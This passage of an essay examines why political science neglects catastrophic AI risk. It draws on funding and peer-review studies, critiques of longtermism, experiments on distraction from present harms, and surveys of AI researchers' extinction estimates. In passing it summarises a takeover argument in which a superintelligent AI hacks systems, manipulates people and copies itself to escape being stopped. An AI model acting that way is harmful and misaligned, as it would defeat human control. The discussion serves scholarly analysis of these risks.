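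Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, studied all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme funds basic research in every academic field, and the data included rejected proposals, so the researchers could calculate success rates. Applicants chose codes for each project from a list of 1,238 research fields and said what percentage of the project belonged to each chosen field. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to score each project's interdisciplinarity from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mixture of very distant fields. A project by biologists and artists would score higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

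Their fitted model gives a success rate of about 20.5% for single-field projects (a score of 0) and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary ones (a score of 1). If each application had an independent chance at those rates, a researcher would need on average about five applications to win one grant for a single-field project and about seven for the most interdisciplinary kind. The penalty appeared in nearly all research fields, and it remained after Bromham and colleagues accounted for applicants' institutions and the number of lead investigators. Projects with more lead investigators did slightly better, so team size doesn't explain the penalty.

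This is probably the most relevant of the large studies, because it covers the social sciences and almost any serious project on AI risk has to combine several fields. But it does not show whether the assessors were biased. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, argues that researchers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project plans to integrate several. Interdisciplinary proposals may also be worse on average, because applicants have to master more material and agree on a common language. Bromham and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation.

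Even if bias caused the whole difference, the effect would be about six percentage points, and roughly four in five single-field proposals also fail. A gap that size could discourage some researchers, but it seems too small to explain why a discipline would barely study a subject.

### How reviewers respond to unfamiliar ideas

An experiment can better separate bias from quality. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school that was awarding grants for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

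Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones. Proposals were assigned at random, so the evaluators' expertise probably caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think the specialists noticed more flaws, and they found little sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

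The medical researchers who knew less about a subject judged it more favorably, which complicates Bammer's worry about badly matched reviewers. If political scientists behave the same way, a referee in international relations would judge the treaty half of a paper on AI more strictly than the technical half, so the part closest to ordinary political science might hurt the paper most.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A straight line fitted to evaluators' scores falls by about 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel. But evaluators apparently liked some novelty, since scores rose with it at first and the drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

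The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise. It rests on 689 of the pairs, and nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal without changing anything else about it. Boudreau and colleagues added many controls but could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. The evaluators were also reading medical proposals of about six pages, in a field where reviewers can expect laboratory tests to show who was right. A referee for a political science journal reads a finished paper and, if it is about superhuman AI, may not expect the question to be settled soon.

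Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in evaluators' scores, so a single negative review of a paper on AI is weak evidence of either the paper's quality or the field's attitude to its subject.

None of these studies measures how much less scholars in a discipline value work when it is about the future. A paper on a future AI arms race could stay within one subfield and cite the usual journals, so it would count as neither novel nor interdisciplinary. To measure this, researchers could show political scientists two versions of the same abstract, one about a past technology and one about a future technology, and ask which author they would rather hire.

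### A two-year wait for publication

Delay does further harm when the subject changes quickly. One measure of how fast AI is changing is a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic both estimate that time horizons have recently been doubling about every four months.

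Suppose a political scientist starts a study of AI agents, and a journal publishes it two years later. If the agents' time horizon doubles every four months, it would double six times over those two years, growing by a factor of 64. If agents could handle one-hour tasks when the study began, those available at publication could handle 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work.

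The answer depends heavily on the assumed pace. With a doubling every seven months, about the rate over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 in two years. METR, the research organisation that produces the measurements, calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the example, the horizon would pass 16 hours after 16 months, so those tests could not confirm that the trend had continued for the remaining eight months of the two years. It would be unwise to plan a career by extending the four-month doubling over a six-year tenure clock, which gives 18 doublings and would turn a one-hour task into about 130 years of full-time work.

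A 64-fold increase in time horizon does not make a paper 64 times more out of date. An estimate of how well a particular chatbot persuades voters may be obsolete before a referee reads it, but a study of how inspectors caught states cheating on arms agreements will stay useful for decades. So will work on many political questions about long-term AI risk, such as who has the authority to stop a dangerous project. Publication delay therefore better explains why researchers avoid studying particular AI systems than why they avoid studying the extreme risks.

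Rapid change in AI hurts scholars who need to say how close the danger is. A doctoral student who bases a dissertation on the assumption that AI agents cannot work unsupervised for a week may have to rewrite it before the defence. Senior colleagues who remember other technologies may reasonably advise the student to choose a subject that changes more slowly.

Scholars can post a draft online, as APSA's task force did, but a draft usually earns less credit than an accepted article. In *Political Science In the Polycrisis*, a 2026 keynote to an online APSA conference, Musgrave proposed changing what earns credit. He pointed out that Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, had published an important argument about research with language models as a LinkedIn post, which departments do not count as scholarship. He suggested that people who write tenure letters ask whether the things they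 count are merely convenient.

Journals may also be getting slower. According to Musgrave, referees decline requests more often, while submissions are rising worldwide and some authors now use AI to produce them. He gives no figures for how long authors wait, but if he is right about the trend, AI is making it harder to publish timely research on the politics of AI.

### Money, jobs and a more urgent subject

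American political scientists now have more immediate worries. Musgrave says the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research for the US government, has formally asked to close its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences and is already dismantling it. An association that represents American social scientists has called the changes potentially existential for them. Musgrave also cites figures that Thomas J. Wood compiled from APSA's listings, which show job postings well below average at every stage of the 2025–26 academic year.

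It is unclear how the shortage of academic jobs affects which topics students choose. A department with one vacancy and many excellent candidates can reject anyone whose work looks odd, which should push students toward safe subjects. But students who don't expect to get an academic job have less reason to choose a safe subject, and might prefer a topic that interests a think tank or an AI company. Some private funders also pay for research on existential risk.

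Losing federal money should hurt large surveys more than most work on extreme AI risk. A theoretical paper on loss of control mainly requires a salary and time. As an example of what is at stake, Musgrave cites the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that scholars could not easily fund themselves.

The crisis of 2025 and 2026 also cannot have caused political science's neglect of AI catastrophe, which began earlier. The main arguments were already available when American universities had more jobs and a working federal funder, but few political scientists took them up. The crisis may still prolong the neglect.

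Many American political scientists would say that the state of their own democracy is a more important subject than long-term AI risk. Taeku Lee, a co-chair of APSA's task force on AI, was also the association's president. In his presidential address, *Epistemic Institutions and the Populism Dilemma* (2026), he argued that the United States had moved beyond slow democratic decline into breakdown, and that political scientists have a special duty to understand the attack on universities, science and the press. He mentioned artificial general intelligence once, among other technological changes, and then turned to misinformation.

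Lee plainly knows about AI, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain his emphasis. He was choosing between two threats and spoke about the one his audience could already see. His address also described colleagues who worry that their departments may not survive and that state legislators may interfere with tenure. It would be strange to call them timid for not writing about superintelligence.

A political scientist who studies democratic breakdown because it seems more urgent than long-term AI risk has set a priority, and that choice should count differently from one made out of fear for a job. Someone who disagrees with the priority has to argue about how likely and how bad the two dangers are. The subjects also overlap. Research on how officials resist or obey a would-be autocrat is useful to anyone who worries that AI could replace those officials.

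### Caution and fashion

A discipline that rewarded every exciting new subject would waste a lot of effort. A department that hires someone into a tenured post for work on a passing fashion may employ them for 30 years. Referees who demand familiar methods will reject some important papers, but they will also reject many bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were over-represented among both the least cited and the most cited, and an editor cannot easily tell in advance which kind a submission is.

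The argument for caution is strongest for permanent appointments and weaker for a single article or a small grant, where a mistake does little harm. It is also a better reason to hold the work to strict standards than to avoid the topic. A scholar can write a careful study of how governments respond to warnings about AI, and a department worried that the topic is a fad can ask whether that scholar would be just as useful if interest in AI collapsed.

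Studying AI may now help a scholar's career more than it harms it. The American Political Science Association has recruited scholars to write about AI, and RAND and Perry World House have commissioned papers on artificial general intelligence itself. In 2017, Roff told political scientists to teach themselves algorithms and computer science. Those who took her advice have skills that companies and governments want, which gives them some protection from a poor academic job market.

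But a young scholar can get most of this benefit by studying AI's present effects. A dissertation on how chatbots influence elections is fashionable, and there are voters to survey and campaigns to compare. An added chapter on how humanity might lose control of AI would have less data to draw on and would prompt more sceptical questions at the job interview. Academic interest in AI could therefore grow for years without much of the new work dealing with the most extreme risks.

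If career pressure discourages work on long-term AI risk, researchers with secure posts should be bolder. Volacu thinks philosophers with stable jobs can offer an independent view of AI because they are mostly free of economic pressure. Wang and colleagues leave open whether junior or senior researchers produce more novel work. The three co-chairs of the APSA volume are established professors whose jobs do not depend on how referees view work on superintelligence, yet the abstracts of its main chapters do not mention loss of control. The co-chairs may have kept habits they learned as junior scholars, or they may have considered the subject and decided that it did not deserve a chapter.

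## Objections to the politics, funding and values behind the subject

Some tenured scholars know the arguments about AI catastrophe and still reject the way the best-known researchers present it. They may distrust the donors who fund the research, disagree with the moral theory behind much of it, or fear how a frightened government might use it. Nobody knows how many political scientists think this way, but several critics have explained their reasons in detail. Some of these reasons are objections only to the movement that raised the subject, while others would apply no matter who did the research.

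### Wealthy donors and science fiction

Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University's Fletcher School, runs a course on the end of the world, so he evidently considers it a fit subject for political science. In a 2024 essay he explained why so few people work on preventing such disasters. People respond better to urgent crises than to emerging threats, and few organisations exist mainly to prevent disasters. Voters reward politicians for handling a crisis but almost never for preventing one, because to credit prevention they would have to imagine what would otherwise have happened.

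Drezner argues that few interest groups form around existential risks because everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe, whether or not they helped to pay for it, and because the danger may seem decades away. With so few groups involved, anyone willing to spend money has an outsized influence. He says these people have been very rich men who read a lot of bad science fiction, and who can think about the far future because setbacks in the near future hardly hurt them. Superintelligent AI has no real-world parallel, so it doesn't surprise him that people borrow their ideas about it from fiction.

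Drezner thinks this explains the rise of both longtermism and effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. In his view, both take reasonable assumptions to absurd extremes. But the two movements often give opposite advice about AI, so a donor's wealth and the novels they read evidently do not determine their views on it.

The field receives a lot of money for its size. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of these risks were existential.

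The source of funding does not show whether the danger is real. Price says good safety procedures should filter out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the warning. Funding can affect credibility if a few donors pay most of the people qualified to assess a claim, because researchers who reach unwelcome conclusions may then struggle to find work. But political scientists have accepted that problem before. Much of early nuclear deterrence theory came from RAND while the US Air Force funded its research, and scholars elsewhere criticised the theory instead of abandoning the subject.

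Drezner himself wants more people to study existential risk. He asks philanthropic foundations to fund better thinking about it, because otherwise interested scholars will gravitate towards the plutocrats and avoid criticising them. If every political scientist who distrusts the donors stays away, the donors' influence will grow.

### A contested theory of value

When they wrote their paper, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They were criticising their own field. They argue that it grew out of what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

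- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Transhumanism holds that there is value in people becoming, or creating, beings with much longer and richer lives.
- Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

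These beliefs affect what counts as an existential risk. Nick Bostrom's typology includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find this very strange. Later definitions refer more neutrally to humanity's "potential", but people still have to decide what that potential is before they can say what threatens it.

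The beliefs also lead to calculations that make almost any present concern look trivial. Cremer and Kemp discuss one in which Bostrom gives a 1% chance to a future containing 10⁵⁴ people. On those figures, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives, about 10²² times the number of people alive today. The result depends almost entirely on a guess about the size of the future population.

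Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they object to relying on a single unusual view when nobody is certain which moral theory is right and the decisions affect everyone.

This is a strong objection to Bostrom's definition, but it gives little reason to ignore AI catastrophe, which people can fear without being longtermists. Cremer and Kemp agree that extinction should concern people with very different moral theories. They therefore propose studying how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of extinction and of what makes a future good. A political scientist could then investigate whether an arms race makes loss of control more likely, without taking a position on the value of 10⁵⁴ people. Choosing which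 catastrophes to study would still involve values, so Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly.

The techno-utopian approach may be less dominant than Cremer and Kemp suggest. One reader, who came to the field from public health, replied that strong longtermism and transhumanism had never held much appeal, and that extinction seemed like the limiting case of ordinary risk research. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on citation counts. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations together, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative framework had 24. However, Bostrom's papers were older, and people who cite a paper may disagree with it.

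They also propose using methods from climate science and disaster research, which treat a hazard as only one part of a risk. Suppose an AI agent could disable a power grid. The agent is the hazard, the hospitals that depend on the grid are part of the exposure, and a lack of backup generators is a vulnerability. A clumsy government response could do further damage. Political scientists may have little to add about the agent, but they know a good deal about why governments fail to maintain backup systems and how governments behave in emergencies.

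### Emergency powers and democratic control

Cremer and Kemp also worry that research on existential risk could make a catastrophe more likely. Governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers and then kept them, and few threats are more frightening than extinction. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led it to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Political scientists call this securitisation, meaning that politicians move an issue from ordinary politics into national security, where officials face less public scrutiny.

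Cremer and Kemp's main example is a paper in which Bostrom imagines a world where a single person could easily make a weapon of mass destruction. To prevent this, everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor with help from AI. Bostrom presents this surveillance as a response to a hypothetical technology, but Cremer and Kemp point out that he published the paper in a policy journal and included policy recommendations.

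Cremer and Kemp want more attention given to banning or delaying dangerous technologies, options they say researchers in the field dismiss too quickly. They cite a 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. That precedent is encouraging, but weather modification never had anything like the commercial value of AI. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would also need inspectors with access to data centres and some way to punish violators, so it could raise some of the same worries about state power.

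Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to consider policies on existential risk and ordinary citizens to approve them. They expect voters to reject policies that sacrifice living people for a speculative future, and not to tolerate risks that could kill them. Drezner's account of voters casts doubt on the second expectation, because elections will do little to encourage prevention if people rarely credit politicians for preventing disasters. Both views could be right, because members of an assembly spend days hearing evidence while most voters do not. Political scientists could test this by giving an assembly and an ordinary sample of voters the same choice about AI. But even a good assembly would represent only people alive now, so it could not settle how much future generations should count.

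### How the field received the criticism

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over it, including over whether to publish it. It had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers. She said that some people, often senior scholars in the field, had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders, though she did not know whether that fear was justified.

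One reader replied by publicly offering to fund detailed criticism of longtermism, and another thought the movement was unusually open to criticism. Cremer named none of the scholars who had opposed publication, so outsiders cannot check her account. But fear of losing money can silence critics even if funders would not have punished them, much as fear of rejection can keep a political scientist from writing about superintelligence. A young scholar who takes AI catastrophe seriously but dislikes longtermism could face both pressures, even though they work in opposite directions.

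Some readers also rejected the demand that the field represent the wider public. One argued that every moral view might do better, by its own standards, if it had extra influence over the things it cared about most. Longtermists would then have a disproportionate say in the small field of existential risk, and people with other values could have more say elsewhere. This argument works well enough for research but much less well for policy, because global surveillance or a halt to AI development would affect everyone, including people who reject longtermism.

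In May 2023, Cremer's and Kemp's institutes held a workshop on the issue. Researchers who attended agreed in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field did not yet have the variety of methods and perspectives it needed, and they committed to changing that. Cremer and Kemp published their paper in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Many of the field's own members therefore agree with critics who say its outlook is narrow, although a promise to broaden the field does not show that anyone has done so.

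### Accountability for present systems

AlgorithmWatch is an advocacy organisation that investigates how companies and governments use automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make AGI its sole focus.

Critics object to treating AGI as inevitable. If everyone assumes it is coming, people debate how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it, or who should decide. This is a fair criticism of many company statements, but it doesn't apply to people who worry about AGI and want to stop companies from building it.

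Loi and colleagues also think numbers give a false sense of precision, because surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements rather than observed frequencies. When analysts multiply these judgements by a huge future population, human rights and dignity drop out of the comparison because nobody can express them in the same units. Loi and colleagues conclude that real dialogue with longtermists is impossible while longtermists use this method. That conclusion is too strong, because even longtermists who reason this way can agree with AlgorithmWatch on a particular law.

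Loi and colleagues argue that violations of human rights could weaken democracy, that weaker democracies could be worse at cooperating, and that the world could then fail to deal with an existential threat. They consider this indirect route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI, and they suggest that longtermists may neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that showing such a bias would require empirical research. This is their most interesting argument for political scientists, who already study each link in the chain and could examine it without any expertise in computer science.

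Loi and colleagues are less convincing about corporate motives. They argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. But governments that fear extinction may impose expensive rules or stop a project altogether, long before anyone knows whether the fear was justified. Loi and colleagues also report that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They call this direct influence, but the placement shows only access, not that the fellow changed the senator's mind.

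### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

The most familiar objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The 2023 *Nature* editorial made this claim, as scholars had earlier. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee from the arts and humanities said that stories about AGI are vivid and easy to talk about, but this does not make AGI the greatest risk.

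Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024, with 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts, all about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results.

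Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about catastrophe should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. The adjusted P-values account for the large number of hypotheses in the studies. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

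| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
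| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The distraction claim predicts such a fall, but the larger Study 3 did not find one. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely there.

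In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the question asked them to suppose the harm had happened. These impact ratings are hard to interpret, because people who give similar scores to a catastrophe for humanity and to job losses or biased decisions are probably not using the scale to compare total harm.

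The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about catastrophe does not make the public care much less about present harms, but they cannot show what happens after years of such coverage. More importantly for academic disciplines, they do not test how universities, journals and funders divide their attention and money. Unlike survey participants, who can rate both kinds of harm highly, funders with fixed budgets have to leave some work unsupported.

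Suppose a government spends £10 million a year on research into discrimination and privacy in AI systems. Warnings about extinction might persuade it to move £3 million of that to research on loss of control, which would hurt work on present harms, or to fund that research with £5 million in new money, which would not. Public concern could be the same in both cases, so to find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow grants over several years and estimate what funders would otherwise have supported.

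People on both sides sometimes overlook this limit. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, is more careful, saying that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

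Extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages, not testing the distraction claim.

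Within political science, the APSA volume gives little sign so far of extinction crowding out other work on AI.

### The scholarly case for scepticism

The academic debate about AI catastrophe is lopsided. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that sceptics argue their case in newspapers, interviews and blog posts but have seldom developed it in scholarly publications. They name a 2022 paper by Müller and Cannon as an exception. They based this finding on their reading of the literature, not a systematic count, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. But the finding is plausible, because scholars who think a subject is a waste of time have little reason to spend a year writing about it. Even Thorstad, who has written far more criticism than most, made his distraction argument on his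 blog.

When sceptics don't explain their objections in print, it is harder to tell why a discipline is silent. If sceptical political scientists published their reasons, colleagues could answer them, and doctoral students could see which objections had survived. Swoboda and colleagues tried to make up for this by restating three popular arguments as explicit premises and conclusions.

Swoboda and colleagues consider four ways in which talk of extinction might do harm through distraction, and find little evidence for any of them. Such talk might attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate the policy debate, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's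 governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. These examples count against a strong version of the claim, but they are a few American cases, and a lack of evidence for distraction does not show that none has occurred. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

Another argument is that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human weakness, when people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, societies should deal with those failings, which they have good reason to do anyway, and need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous. They add that if every possible mistake counts as human weakness, the argument is no help in deciding what to do. These are good replies to the claim that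 research on superintelligence is unnecessary, but they don't address a more modest claim that many political scientists would find attractive, which is that research on reckless companies and weak regulators is valuable whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

The last argument is that people will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamper-proof computer. Richards and colleagues point out that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy ran without human workers, which is a long way off. Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to rely on such chances once a superintelligence existed, because it could hack into systems, manipulate people and copy itself elsewhere. But they define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every area, so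 their conclusion follows largely from the definition. It applies much less to systems that are better than people at some things and worse at others, which people might still be able to stop.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the chance to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree not to go ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and no leading company joined it. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies will not stop when the stakes are higher. But this is only one case, and the request was voluntary and came before any serious accident. Companies might behave differently under a law, or after a disaster that frightened their investors. Political scientists could compare the failed pause with earlier attempts to restrain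 a profitable technology. Sceptics who trust people to stop in time have as much reason to want that research as those who don't.

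## What researchers and doctoral students say about the arguments

Sceptics of AI catastrophe rarely publish their reasons, so the best way to learn them is to ask. There seems to be no published survey of what political science doctoral students think about existential risk from AI. The closest evidence comes from machine-learning researchers, some of them doctoral students, and from mixed audiences such as people at a public lecture.

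Machine-learning researchers are an imperfect guide to how political scientists think, because they know much more about how AI systems work and many have a professional stake in AI's success. But they also depend on supervisors and referees, and like other people, most of them probably first came across the idea of dangerous AI in films. If they find the arguments uninteresting, political scientists may do so for similar reasons.

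### How worried AI researchers are

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

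The 3.4% figure depends partly on how Karanam divided the categories. Karanam did most of the sorting by hand, and an answer could apparently get several labels, because the percentages add up to about 137%. Some other labels cover closely related fears: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, this means up to 10.4% of answers touched on the dangers of very capable AI, about as many as mentioned malicious use. The answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went into yet another category.

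Several of the worries are political. Concentration of power appeared in 3.9% of answers, slightly more than existential risk. But only 0.2% of answers, from about seven people, mentioned geopolitics, the focus of most work on AGI by international relations scholars.

The research group AI Impacts gets more alarming results by asking for probabilities. It surveys people who have published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and which the paper describes as the largest of its kind. Asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 5%.

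AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the median had doubled to 10%. The mean rose less, to 18.3% from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives for 2023. People probably answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can double when only a modest number change their minds. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

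These results are compatible with the London survey because the questions are different. A researcher might think that fake videos will almost certainly damage elections and that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity. They could easily name the videos if asked for their biggest worry. The AI Impacts survey contains evidence of this pattern in a single sample. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

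It is still odd that so few people named extinction. Anyone who gave it a 10% chance and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put it far above misinformation. The question also covered loss of power without extinction, but this hardly lowers the expected deaths enough to change the ranking. Either most researchers do not rank their worries this way, or they do not hold their stated probabilities very firmly.

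Both are plausible, and there is good evidence for the second. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2042. For a question about when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The questions are not identical, but a 56-year gap suggests that researchers' answers depend heavily on wording. The extinction figures are good evidence that many AI researchers do not rule out a catastrophe, but only weak evidence that they have worked out how likely it is.

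### Complaints about the surveys

Some AI researchers think the AI Impacts survey questions create the alarm they are supposed to measure. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part, objecting that some of them told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

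The question that produced the 5% median asked about future advances in AI without assuming that any particular machine will exist, so Dietterich's complaint does not apply to it. Van Erven's still does, because someone who has never thought about extinction has to invent a scenario on the spot or pick a number that sounds modest, as both 1% and 5% do. The open question in London avoids this problem, but people answering it may leave out a danger they would take seriously if reminded of it.

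Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them would probably have lowered the estimates, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers do not use the language of catastrophe. Mitchell also suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. If so, the survey is more useful for learning what young scholars think.

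Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that promotes work on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction and that her colleagues' views varied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says that misunderstandings have made the methods look less robust than they are, and acknowledges that a terse description of the 2022 survey may have contributed.

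The low response rate is a more serious problem than the funding. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers to take the latest survey, and about 10% replied. Roughly 760 people gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of 10% or more, which is less than 4% of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 4% to 96%, depending on what the others think. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey cannot show how far its 51% figure is from the true share.

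Opinion may also have changed since December 2024. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The non-profit Palisade Research then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high". According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

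Two months later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 sample, 34% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% chose faster progress. The two surveys may have differed in their respondents and questions, so the large apparent shift may not reflect a change in opinion.

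### Whether sceptics know the arguments

People who have spent years on AI safety often suspect that sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, of whom 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of the 1,090 had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students in machine learning. Field does not report how many of the students replied.

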